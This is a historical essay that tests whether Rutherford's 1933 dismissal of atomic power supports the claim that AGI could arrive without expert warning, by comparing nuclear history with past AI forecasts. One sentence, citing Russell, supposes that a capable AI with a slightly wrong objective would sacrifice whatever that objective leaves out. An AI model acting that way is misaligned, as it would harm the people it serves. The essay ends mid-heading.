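# Does Rutherford's "moonshine" misprediction show that AGI could arrive without expert warning?

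## What Rutherford said in 1933 and how atomic energy arrived by 1945

Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in September 1933 that people who hoped to draw power from atoms were "talking moonshine". Less than twelve years later, the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, have since used the episode to argue that experts may fail to see artificial general intelligence (AGI) coming. AGI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. An expert warning here means a public statement by people who know the field that a development is near, made early enough to act on. Whether the atomic bomb came without such a warning is less clear than the anecdote suggests.

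### The versions of the remark

On 11 September 1933, Rutherford opened a discussion of transmutation, the turning of one element into another, at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. His "moonshine" remark survives in press reports and a biography, which differ on how much he ruled out.

*Splitting the atom before the atom had been split* (2024) quotes the next morning's Times report, in which Rutherford discussed firing protons at atoms. He said one collision might release far more energy than the proton brought, but he expected no net gain over all the protons fired. He called the method "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". His "moonshine" remark came after this and was broader, covering anyone who sought power from the transformation of atoms by any means.

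The New York Times of the same day included a condition in Rutherford's statement. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how scientists received the discovery of fission, quotes him as rejecting the use of atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Taken literally, that is not a forecast. Four days later, the journal Nature left out the condition in its report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), which mentions a "timely word of warning" to people who look to transmutation for power that "such expectations are the merest moonshine".

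Rutherford's most damaging statement about atomic energy appears in the physicist A. S. Eve's 1939 biography of him. Rutherford says there that we cannot control atomic energy to any commercially useful extent, "and I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so". He was wrong, and his forecast had no time limit.

The wording of Rutherford's remarks soon changed as they were repeated. The quotation website Today in Science History has him calling the energy "a very poor kind of thing". A cable in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) said the atom split into "at least 80 constituents", probably a garbled version of his reference to the eighty-odd known elements. Because the reports are so loose, a single adverb in them is weak evidence of his views. He was clearly sure that proton beams would never be a practical source of energy. He was also pessimistic about atomic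 power in general, and had been for years. In 1914 he called the atomic bombs in a recent H. G. Wells novel unpromising, and the Evening Star's *The Power of the Atom* (1923) reported that he doubted anyone could tame the atom.

Other scientists mostly agreed with Rutherford in 1933. Badash and colleagues cite an Associated Press story in which the Columbia physicist I. I. Rabi and two chemists took the same view. Ernest Lawrence, who had built the cyclotron at Berkeley, was less sure. He thought getting energy from atoms was "purely a matter of marksmanship" and planned to keep trying.

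### Why proton beams could not pay

The reaction under discussion came from Rutherford's own laboratory, the Cavendish at Cambridge. According to the CERN Courier, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium there with a beam of protons on 14 April 1932. When a proton enters a lithium nucleus, they form two helium nuclei that fly apart with about 17 MeV between them. (One MeV, a million electronvolts, is the energy a proton gains in crossing a million volts.) The first beam ran at 0.28 MeV, so each proton that caused the reaction released about sixty times its own energy. The New York Times' *Atom Torn Apart, Yielding 60% More Energy Than Used* (1932) seems to have misreported sixty times as 60 percent.

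The same headline carried the catch, which was that the experimenters succeeded only once in every 10,000,000 attempts. Protons and nuclei both have a positive charge and repel each other, and a nucleus is a minute target. Nearly every proton misses and ends up warming the lithium. With protons of 0.5 MeV the account runs:

- Energy in: 10,000,000 protons × 0.5 MeV = 5,000,000 MeV
- Energy out: 1 hit × 17 MeV = 17 MeV

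That is roughly 300,000 units of energy used for each one recovered. To break even, one proton in 34 would have to hit. Rutherford himself gave a lower success rate, one in 100 million, in a January 1936 lecture summarised by Badash and colleagues. At 0.5 MeV a proton, that makes the loss about three million to one. Faster protons hit more often but take more energy to accelerate, and no plausible tuning closes a gap of that size, so Rutherford was right about proton beams and lithium. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, likens the scheme to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN.

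James Chadwick discovered the neutron at the Cavendish early in 1932. Neutrons carry no charge, so the nucleus does not repel them, and even a slow one can get in. But in 1933, producing neutrons meant bombarding some other element with charged particles, with the same prohibitively high rate of misses. A chain reaction solves this problem because each nuclear reaction releases neutrons that set off further reactions.

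Suppose every neutron absorbed by a nucleus releases two more, and both are absorbed by other nuclei. One reaction leads to two, then four, then eight, and after *n* steps to 2ⁿ. A kilogram of uranium-235, the isotope later used in the Hiroshima bomb, contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms, so about eighty doublings would use it up. In practice some neutrons escape or are absorbed without causing another reaction, so growth depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from each reaction that cause another. After *n* steps the rate has changed by a factor of *kⁿ*. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies out. At exactly one it gives steady heat, and above one it grows until the material blows itself apart or someone stops it. The energy needed to produce the first neutron hardly matters, so Rutherford's arithmetic, though correct, had no bearing on whether such a reaction existed.

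### Szilard's missing element

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in London. *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split* quotes his recollection that, as a traffic light turned green, he thought of an element that "would emit two neutrons when it absorbed one neutron". A large enough mass of such an element could sustain a chain reaction.

That account puts the moment on the day after Rutherford spoke. Decades later, Szilard himself could place the meeting only between August and October, and elsewhere he said simply that the idea came in the autumn. Badash and colleagues give a different order of events, in which Szilard first took Rutherford a two-stage scheme that used alpha particles (helium nuclei) and protons. Rutherford, who knew how seldom such collisions succeed, was exasperated, and Szilard told his friend Edward Teller that he had been "thrown out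 of Rutherford's office". They suggest that this rebuff may have turned Szilard's mind to neutrons. The dates are too uncertain to confirm the popular story that Rutherford was refuted overnight.

Szilard did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction, though he suspected beryllium. He hoped to hire someone to test all 92 elements, but the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to find him the £2,000 for it. British physicists showed no enthusiasm. In the spring of 1934 Szilard applied for a patent, which he later assigned to the Admiralty to keep it secret, because he knew from reading Wells what a working chain reaction would mean.

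The patent does not involve fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus such as uranium. Its main example is a chain of reactions that alternates between carbon and beryllium. A carbon nucleus absorbs a particle made of two neutrons and emits an ordinary neutron, then a beryllium nucleus absorbs that neutron and emits another two-neutron particle. Each reaction triggers only one more, so the number of reactions per step does not grow, and nobody had observed the two-neutron particle. Szilard also suggested that beryllium might turn one neutron into two free ones. That would multiply the neutrons, but a calculation with the correct masses shows that each reaction absorbs about 1.7 MeV instead of releasing energy. A physicist who read the patent in 1934 could reasonably have put it aside.

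Szilard's error about beryllium was understandable, because the published mass of helium was wrong and made beryllium look ready to break up and release energy. His patent application of March 1934 also named uranium and thorium as elements that might carry a chain of ordinary neutrons, and the patent described a critical mass beyond which the material would explode. But he picked uranium because it is radioactive, and had no idea that it could split in two. He had worked out correctly what would follow if a suitable element existed, but he could not say that one did. His reasoning was also no expert warning, since he deliberately kept it from the public.

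He was not quite alone. In 1934, someone asked the Soviet theorist Lev Landau whether nuclear energy was science fiction. Landau replied that it seemed so with charged particles, but that a neutron reaction that released more neutrons would make it possible.

### Jenkin's thesis

The historian of science John Jenkin has proposed that Rutherford's dismissals were insincere. In a 2011 paper that *Advent calendar #23* summarises and quotes, he argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might unlock the nucleus, foresaw a dreadful weapon, and followed "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" it. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford foresaw the danger and chose not to say so, which is arguably a more worrying failure than a misprediction.

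Some evidence suggests that Rutherford took atomic energy more seriously than his 1933 remark implies. In 1916, according to the New Statesman (2025), he hoped that nobody would find the method for releasing it "until man is living at peace with his neighbours". Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that work on nuclear transformations might one day matter to the country's defence. Hankey took this as a serious intuition, but Badash and colleagues cannot tell whether it was one or just talk. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, Rutherford understood by the 1930s that a plentiful supply of neutrons would release atomic energy, though he knew of no such supply.

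Rutherford's public statements count against Jenkin's suggestion that he disguised his real view. In his January 1936 lecture, which Nature printed, he said that slow neutrons opened "new possibilities" if someone could produce them with little energy. Someone trying to hide the prospect of atomic energy would probably not have mentioned the approach that later worked. His private remarks don't suggest concealment either. In 1922 he wrote to a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible it would have happened long ago on so old a planet, and that he slept soundly. That letter predates the discovery of the neutron by ten years, so it cannot settle what he believed in 1933. Later in the decade Szilard told him of his fear that chain reactions would be misused, the same fear Jenkin supposes Rutherford held, but Badash and colleagues find no sign that it moved him before he died in 1937.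 The record fits a cautious man who disliked newspaper fantasies and kept a small reservation about neutrons. Jenkin may be right, but this evidence is too weak to show that Rutherford deliberately disguised his views.

### Fission and the open debate of 1939

Experts did not become more optimistic about atomic energy as the discovery of fission approached. Einstein discouraged hopes for it in December 1934. Niels Bohr, perhaps the leading nuclear theorist of the day, said in January 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, by contrast, had predicted explosive nuclear chain reactions in 1935. Badash and colleagues explain the general pessimism by noting that in forty years of experiments physicists had seen nuclei shed only small fragments, so nobody expected a heavy one to break in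 half. Even the optimists were mostly counting on improved versions of known processes.

In the last days of 1938 Szilard himself gave up. He wrote to the Admiralty to ask it to withdraw the patent.

That same December, in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, an element of medium weight, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner, Hahn's exiled colleague, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the neutron had set the uranium nucleus wobbling like a drop of liquid until it split in two, releasing about 200 MeV. Frisch confirmed this by experiment on 13 January 1939. When Bohr heard the explanation, he struck his forehead and cried, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Szilard cabled London asking that his letter be disregarded.

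Some physicists thought of a bomb at once. Szilard told the banker Lewis Strauss about atomic bombs on 25 January, the day before Bohr and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi announced fission at a conference in Washington. At Berkeley, J. Robert Oppenheimer thought he had proved that fission was impossible, but a few hours later he saw the pulses on a colleague's oscilloscope, and he was soon talking about explosives. Frisch missed the possibility, though he had helped to discover fission. When a colleague suggested a chain reaction, he reasoned that if one could occur, uranium ore would not still be in the ground. This is close to Rutherford's argument of 1922, and it fails because engineers could purify and arrange uranium in ways that do not occur in the ground.

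Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes how Rabi took Szilard's concern to Fermi, who answered "Nuts!" When asked to explain, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility", which he then put at 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent is not remote if we may die of it. The page places this exchange right after the traffic light episode of 1933, but Badash and colleagues date "Nuts!" to about 1 February 1939, after the discovery of fission, when Szilard was asking Fermi to keep results secret. So Fermi was estimating the odds on an open experimental question, whether fission released enough neutrons, and one outcome cannot show that 10 percent was an unreasonable estimate. Odds of 10 percent were still a poor reason for doing nothing, and by March Fermi had agreed to hold back papers.

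That spring, groups in Paris and New York measured between 2 and 3.5 neutrons per fission (the true average is about 2.5). A chain reaction needs only one of them to cause another fission, so some could be lost. But Bohr had suggested that slow neutrons split only the isotope uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium, so the doubt was now whether industry could separate enough of it. On 16 April Bohr told colleagues at Princeton that a bomb was out of the question, since the separation "would take the entire efforts of a country".

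Newspapers reported all this. The popular Science News Letter linked fission to explosives as early as 11 February, though only to reassure its readers. At the American Physical Society's meeting in late April, reporters heard Bohr say that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could devastate the area for miles around a laboratory. Physicists there disagreed about whether anyone could build a practical bomb. Badash and colleagues conclude that anyone who could read in 1939 could have known that such weapons were conceivable. They also find that most nuclear physicists thought the weapon was far off and would be a job for the next generation. The public therefore had much less warning that a bomb was near than that one was possible.

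### Who heard in private

Governments also heard quickly, but mostly showed little interest. Fermi briefed the US Navy in March 1939; it was more interested in submarine engines than in bombs, and offered $1,500 for research. In Germany, the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office on 24 April about a possible explosive, and by the summer the army had an office for nuclear research. British ministers moved to secure Belgian uranium the same week as the letter. Yet when war began in September, the British government's chief scientific adviser, Henry Tizard, believed that nobody could make a bomb.

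Szilard had by then drafted the letter to President Roosevelt that Einstein signed, dated 2 August 1939. It described a bomb that might destroy a whole port but would probably be too heavy for an aircraft. An intermediary delivered the letter on 11 October, and Roosevelt set up a committee. According to *The atomic bomb* (2026), the committee allotted $6,000 that month for uranium and graphite. Badash and colleagues write that the money arrived early in 1940. They think the committee might have let the project lapse if nobody had pushed it.

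Scientists in the United States did not widely censor their own work on fission until mid-1940. Szilard's voluntary ban on publication had collapsed in the spring of 1939, when Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its neutron results. That June, the German physicist Siegfried Flügge described in a scientific journal how uranium might explode in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

Experts had reason to change their minds after the spring of 1940, when Frisch, now in Birmingham, and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb needed only a few kilograms of uranium-235, where others had assumed tons. They also proposed a way to bring the pieces together fast enough to keep the bomb from going off too soon. Their work saved a British programme that was close to abandonment and spurred on the American one. The two programmes eventually merged in the Manhattan Project. In Chicago on 2 December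 1942, Fermi's team started, controlled and shut down the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite. Less than four years earlier, Fermi had put the chance of such a reaction at one in ten.

The pile made it much less likely that some unknown law of nature would prevent a bomb, though it did not prove that one would work. It also offered a second route to a bomb, because reactors turn the common form of uranium into plutonium, which also splits readily. The United States pursued both routes, at a cost of about two billion dollars. Bohr was roughly right that the work would take the efforts of a whole country, but wrong to think that no country would make them. The Hiroshima bomb of 6 August 1945 used uranium-235, and the Nagasaki bomb, three days later, used plutonium. In 1943 and 1944, the people who could have told the public that such a weapon was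 near were building it and were under orders to keep it secret.

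## AI forecasts from 1955 to 2016 that came too early

Rutherford thought atomic power was far off when it was close. His error was a missed arrival, a forecast that a development is far off or impossible, made shortly before it happens. Most of the famous errors about AI before 2016 were false alarms, forecasts that a development was near when it was not. Sceptics bring them up whenever someone says that AGI is near, though some of the original texts promised less than later accounts suggest.

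### The Dartmouth summer

Artificial intelligence got its name from a grant application by the mathematicians John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky and two colleagues from industry, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), they asked for ten men to spend two months of 1956 trying to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" in that time, but they did not promise a thinking machine. McCarthy was more optimistic. Hertog, in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, quotes his hope that his design for a thinking machine would be nearly ready to program by the summer of 1956.

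The Rockefeller Foundation gave half the money. Fifty years later, McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Workshop* that the participants came at different times and mostly pursued their own research. The stars were Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who stayed a few days and presented a program that proved theorems in logic. The program was arguably a significant advance, but they had brought it with them. McCarthy had hoped for a breakthrough towards human-level AI, but it did not come, and in 2006 he thought human-level AI still needed new ideas.

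### Ten years to a chess champion

In a November 1957 talk, written with Newell and published early in 1958, Simon announced that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected the range of problems these machines could handle to match that of the human mind "in a visible future". He gave no date for this, but he predicted four narrower feats within ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from the talk.

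| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra open since the 1930s; AI proofs of famous open problems came only in the 2020s |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date; in 1997 an audience in Oregon took a piece by David Cope's composing program for Bach |
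| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about them | This never became true of most theories |

Simon admitted that successful programs were "still very few". One could tell the letter A from the letter O, and another played fair checkers. Chess was much harder than checkers, partly because it has more possible moves. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert of MIT gives 7 legal moves per position as a plausible average for checkers and 30 for chess. At those averages, looking six moves ahead means examining about 118,000 sequences (7⁶) in checkers and 729 million (30⁶) in chess. Chess programs therefore had to discard most moves unexamined, and nobody knew how to make them do that as well as a good player does. In October 1960, the chess program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old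 novice in 35 moves.

That story comes from *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a polemic by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who also found a forecast that had already failed. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. He had just recalled that three years earlier most people had expected no geometry program to exist by 1960. That underestimate seems to have encouraged him to predict too much.

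Simon never recanted his four predictions of 1957. In a 1998 email exchange titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, he told the computer scientist William Rapaport that they were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again. He had a point about the direction of progress, but the predictions had deadlines, and the one about chess came true about thirty years late.

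### Forecasts of human-level AI

Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, but Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1985 or 1980, and no machine came close by either date. Muehlhauser (2016) doubts that Simon meant human-level AI at all, because in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services, a prediction that has held up better. This defence seems weak, because comparative advantage determines who does a job when both people and machines could do it, and Simon wrote that machines would be technologically able to do any job.

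Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, he meant the 1990s. If the forecast has come true at all, it took about twice as long. The British mathematician I. J. Good was more exact, guessing in 1962 that machines able to redesign themselves would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect around 1994, give or take ten years. His date had moved sixteen years later in the eight years between the two forecasts.

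The most extravagant forecast is probably not genuine. In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in Life magazine that Minsky expected a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach's article contains other errors. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes a Stanford robot as ready to explore the moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that at the time he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that view before 1981, so what Minsky believed in 1970 remains uncertain. Darrach also reported that other researchers told him to allow fifteen years, but that claim comes from the same unreliable article.

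### The two AI winters

Sponsors lost patience with machine translation first. By 1964 five US agencies had spent about $16 million on it. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quotes, explained that researchers had solved many problems quickly and assumed the few that remained were similar, when the early ones were the easiest. In 1966 a government advisory committee, ALPAC, reported that no machine could translate general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". The US government cancelled its funding for translation research.

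In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for the British government. He argued that methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively, as it does in chess. Britain then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, also cut its AI spending around the same time. Many histories call this the first AI winter, though the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, looking at overall funding, counted roughly 1975 to 1985 as a boom.

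Expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules drawn from human specialists, drove that boom. One of them, which configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, in 1981, and the United States and Britain responded with their own programmes. But the rules were expensive to write and maintain, and the systems failed on cases the rules did not cover. In 1987 the market for specialised AI computers collapsed as cheaper general-purpose machines caught up. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without producing the promised computers that could reason and converse.

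AI researchers had publicly warned of this second winter. They coined the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel where senior scientists urged colleagues not to oversell. The second winter is also doubtful evidence about AGI forecasts. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the 1980s was about narrow commercial tools, and the collection of forecasts he used has only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992.

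### Counting the forecasts

That collection began as a database from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used it to test the joke that AI is always twenty years away. The database held 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50 percent chance. If a forecaster gave a date only for partial or superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged.

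Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39 percent). The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern, from which Armstrong and Sotala inferred that the newer ones might share their errors. That does not follow, because people who habitually say "twenty years" will produce the same pattern whether or not they turn out to be right. Armstrong and Sotala called the clustering weak evidence, and about two thirds of the forecasts lie outside it. They found no support for another joke, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death.

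Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the column they had used recorded how a person reached a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, among others, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the data again by occupation, 54 percent of predictions by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for people outside AI and futurism. The groups are small, but "twenty years away" seems to be a more common prediction among people who work on AGI than among AI researchers in general. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* suggests this may be because the people most optimistic about a field are the most likely to enter it.

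Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey results and other doubtful entries. It added a few new predictions, which left 65. All six predictions from before 1980 put AI closer than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of doing so, the chance of all six doing so would be 1 in 64, so the pioneers probably were unusually optimistic. Otherwise, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, forecasts from before and after 2000 place AI about equally far ahead. The median date by which the forecasts consider human-level AI more likely than not is 2037. Most of them therefore cannot be judged wrong yet, and the sceptics' case rests largely on a handful of early predictions.

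### Errors in the other direction

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". About two years later, Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and it beat him soundly. Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction. That is true of the sentence, but the paper also places chess and Go among the activities that would have to await "computers of an entirely different sort". Deep Blue was an ordinary digital computer, only much faster. Muehlhauser still finds Dreyfus's criticism of 1960s methods largely correct, and impressive in hindsight. But Dreyfus wrongly inferred a limit on all digital computers from the failure of those methods, much as Rutherford generalized from proton beams to all atomic power.

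Chess specialists knew when a computer champion was close. Around 1990, the preface to the book *ComputerChess History* described the defeat of the world champion as "in sight". Programs had improved steadily from master level to occasional wins against grandmasters, so specialists had a trend to follow.

Experts had less warning with Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a machine might need ten more years to beat the best players. AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. It used neural networks, trained on human games and on games against itself, to pick out promising moves and judge positions. Despite his expertise, Coulom was wrong by about eight years because this new method made progress faster than the earlier trend.

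### Why researchers underestimated the difficulty

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributes the false alarms to four mistaken assumptions. One is that progress on a narrow task is progress towards general intelligence. Many pioneers believed that a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human thought. When Deep Blue won, McCarthy complained in his review *AI as Sport* (1997) that the amount of computing it needed showed how little anyone understood about intelligence.

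Researchers also assumed that what people find easy would be easy for machines. Logic and calculation are hard for people but were among the first things computers did well, while machines took decades longer to recognise a face or walk across a room. Mitchell adds that researchers misled themselves with names. For example, Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the name General Problem Solver to a program that solved puzzles about missionaries and cannibals. The last assumption she identifies, and the most disputed of the four, is that intelligence resides entirely in the brain and depends little on having a body.

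Her account explains why experts would expect too much too soon. It has nothing to say about Coulom, who expected too little.

### How "soon" gets into the record

The old forecasts show how often predictions of "soon" were wrong. They are not evidence about whether experts would notice AGI shortly before it came, because it did not come in these years, and everyone who called it distant was right whether or not they could have seen it coming.

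Memorable quotations also make the field look more optimistic than it was. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how quickly human-level AI might come. Doubters had less reason to write on the subject because, as *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* puts it, people don't tend to write books about how exciting things are not going to happen for a while. AI Impacts compared public forecasts with surveys of similar people and found that the survey dates were often later, by something like a decade. In 1961 John Pierce of Bell Labs, who later chaired the ALPAC committee, answered Minsky's bets on what computers would eventually do by asking, "Will I live so long?" Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

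The earliest known survey dates from 1972, near the end of what Muehlhauser considers the peak of the hype. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27 percent expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years and 42 percent in more than 50 years. Nearly three quarters therefore rejected the kind of early date the pioneers are famous for predicting. But 50 years had passed by 2022 without AGI, so about six in ten had still been too optimistic.

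## The argument that AGI may come without warning, 2014 to 2021

In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, November 2014), the roboticist Rodney Brooks told people worried about AI to relax. He wrote that a malevolent AI would need to understand the world and outwit people, and that building one would take thousands of scientists and engineers "most likely, centuries". He compared the problem to flight. People had flown winged machines for over a hundred years before anyone got one to land on a branch as birds do, and faster computers alone had not been enough. Brooks also cited Armstrong and Sotala's collection of AI forecasts as a sign that "no one knows, they just guess", which would make his own estimate of centuries a guess too.

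Stuart Russell answered Brooks a few days later, in a discussion on the website Edge to which both contributed. Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) notes that Szilard had his idea the day after Rutherford's speech. Russell concluded that an insight may sometimes overturn an authoritative statement of impossibility within hours, whereas Brooks spoke of centuries. He conceded that "none of this proves" that AI will be the end of the world, but thought it enough to have a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility". He argued for that possibility on the grounds that a highly capable machine with a slightly wrong objective will sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out. He needed the Rutherford story only to answer people who thought AGI too distant to worry about.

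### "Essentially solved"

Russell told the story more boldly in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In this version, Szilard reads the Times at breakfast, goes for a walk and invents the chain reaction. The problem of releasing nuclear energy goes "from impossible to essentially solved in less than twenty-four hours".

That claim is too strong. Rutherford had good reasons to call one method hopeless, but he had not shown that the problem was impossible. Szilard did not solve it on his walk, either. In a recollection quoted by The New York Review of Books, he says he "didn't see at the moment" how to find a suitable element or what experiments he would need. He later admitted that his first hunches were wrong, and he gave up at the end of 1938, just as fission was being discovered.

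Russell's 2014 reply opens with a better date, 3 March 1939, when Szilard's experiment convinced him that the world was "headed for grief". That was almost five and a half years after the walk.

Still, the idea gave Szilard a head start, and when he heard about fission he knew at once what to look for. The physicist Herbert Anderson, who worked on the first atomic pile, thought that reading H. G. Wells had prepared him. The difference between a day and five years matters a great deal for warning, because during those five years a physicist who took Szilard seriously could have named the discovery to watch for, though not its date.

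Russell's conclusion is more modest than his telling of the story. Human Journey's web page about his book *Human Compatible* quotes it: "Betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy, particularly when our future is at stake." In the book, he called achieving AGI in the next few years quite unlikely. According to Dihal's (2020) review, *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, he once told a World Economic Forum meeting, off the record, that superintelligent AI might come within his children's lifetime, and a newspaper had the story in under two hours.

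Russell mainly argued against the inference that if AGI is far off, nothing needs to be done now. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on the book, he asks what people would do if a large asteroid were due to hit the Earth in 2069. They would not wait until 2068 to act, because nobody could say in advance how long the defence would take to build. This argument works even if experts forecast perfectly. Rutherford's misprediction is relevant only to Russell's further claim that they can't. In *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), he wrote that AGI needed conceptual breakthroughs that are "inherently unpredictable", and he quoted John McCarthy's 1977 estimate that it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first, and would arrive in five to 500 years.

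### Yudkowsky's smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky made the fullest case in a 2017 essay, which begins with a psychology experiment. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time. When a student sat with two actors who ignored it, the figure fell to 10 percent. The experimenters also tested eight groups of three ordinary students, and in five of them nobody reported the smoke. If each student had been as likely to report it as a student alone, at least one would have done so in 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³).

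Yudkowsky thinks each student, afraid of looking foolish, tried to seem calm, and the others took that calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. A fire alarm lets people leave without losing face because it creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about the alarm and knows that everyone else knows. It does this despite being weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, and Yudkowsky could not recall an alarm that had turned out to be for a real fire. He argues that nothing short of a running AGI will serve as this kind of alarm for AGI.

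Yudkowsky accepted that there will be signs that AGI is near, but argued that someone can always dispute them. He thought AlphaGo might be one, because it seemed to rest on fairly general methods, whereas Deep Blue had mostly shown that chess was easier than people thought. He also made a stronger claim, that hardly anyone can confidently time a big development more than a year or two ahead. A person could accept the first claim and reject the second, and his historical evidence mostly supports the second.

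### Surprised insiders

Yudkowsky's first historical examples are predictions by people who soon built the technology themselves. He says that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew, and that Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he built a pile that did. The 90 percent figure comes from Fermi's estimate that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility" of 10 percent, which he gave before the decisive measurement was made. Yudkowsky also recalls that Fermi later thought net power would take fifty years, but says he has lost the citation.

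The Wright example comes from a speech Wilbur gave to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908. He said he had told Orville in 1901 that "man would not fly for fifty years", and that he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. He was recalling the remark seven years later, in a story told against himself to admirers. Orville's authorised biographer, Fred Kelly, gives the figure as a thousand years. Either way, Wilbur was discouraged at the time. The brothers' 1901 glider had produced much less lift than the published tables predicted. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of different wing shapes, and in 1902 they had a glider that flew well and that they could control. Wilbur's remark is good evidence that someone two years from success may not feel close to it, but it does not show that he still thought success was far off in 1903.

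Yudkowsky agrees that insiders find out eventually. He writes that Fermi knew perfectly well the Chicago pile was coming three months before it ran, but few other people did. Yudkowsky argues that the best-informed people in a field determine when a breakthrough happens, while most experts judge how far away it is by what they know themselves. An average researcher's "I don't see how to do it" is therefore weak evidence about what the leading project can do. He thought that in the simplest scenario for AGI, people outside a secret project would see little sign of it until the equivalent of Hiroshima.

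### Better tools, or a different reaction

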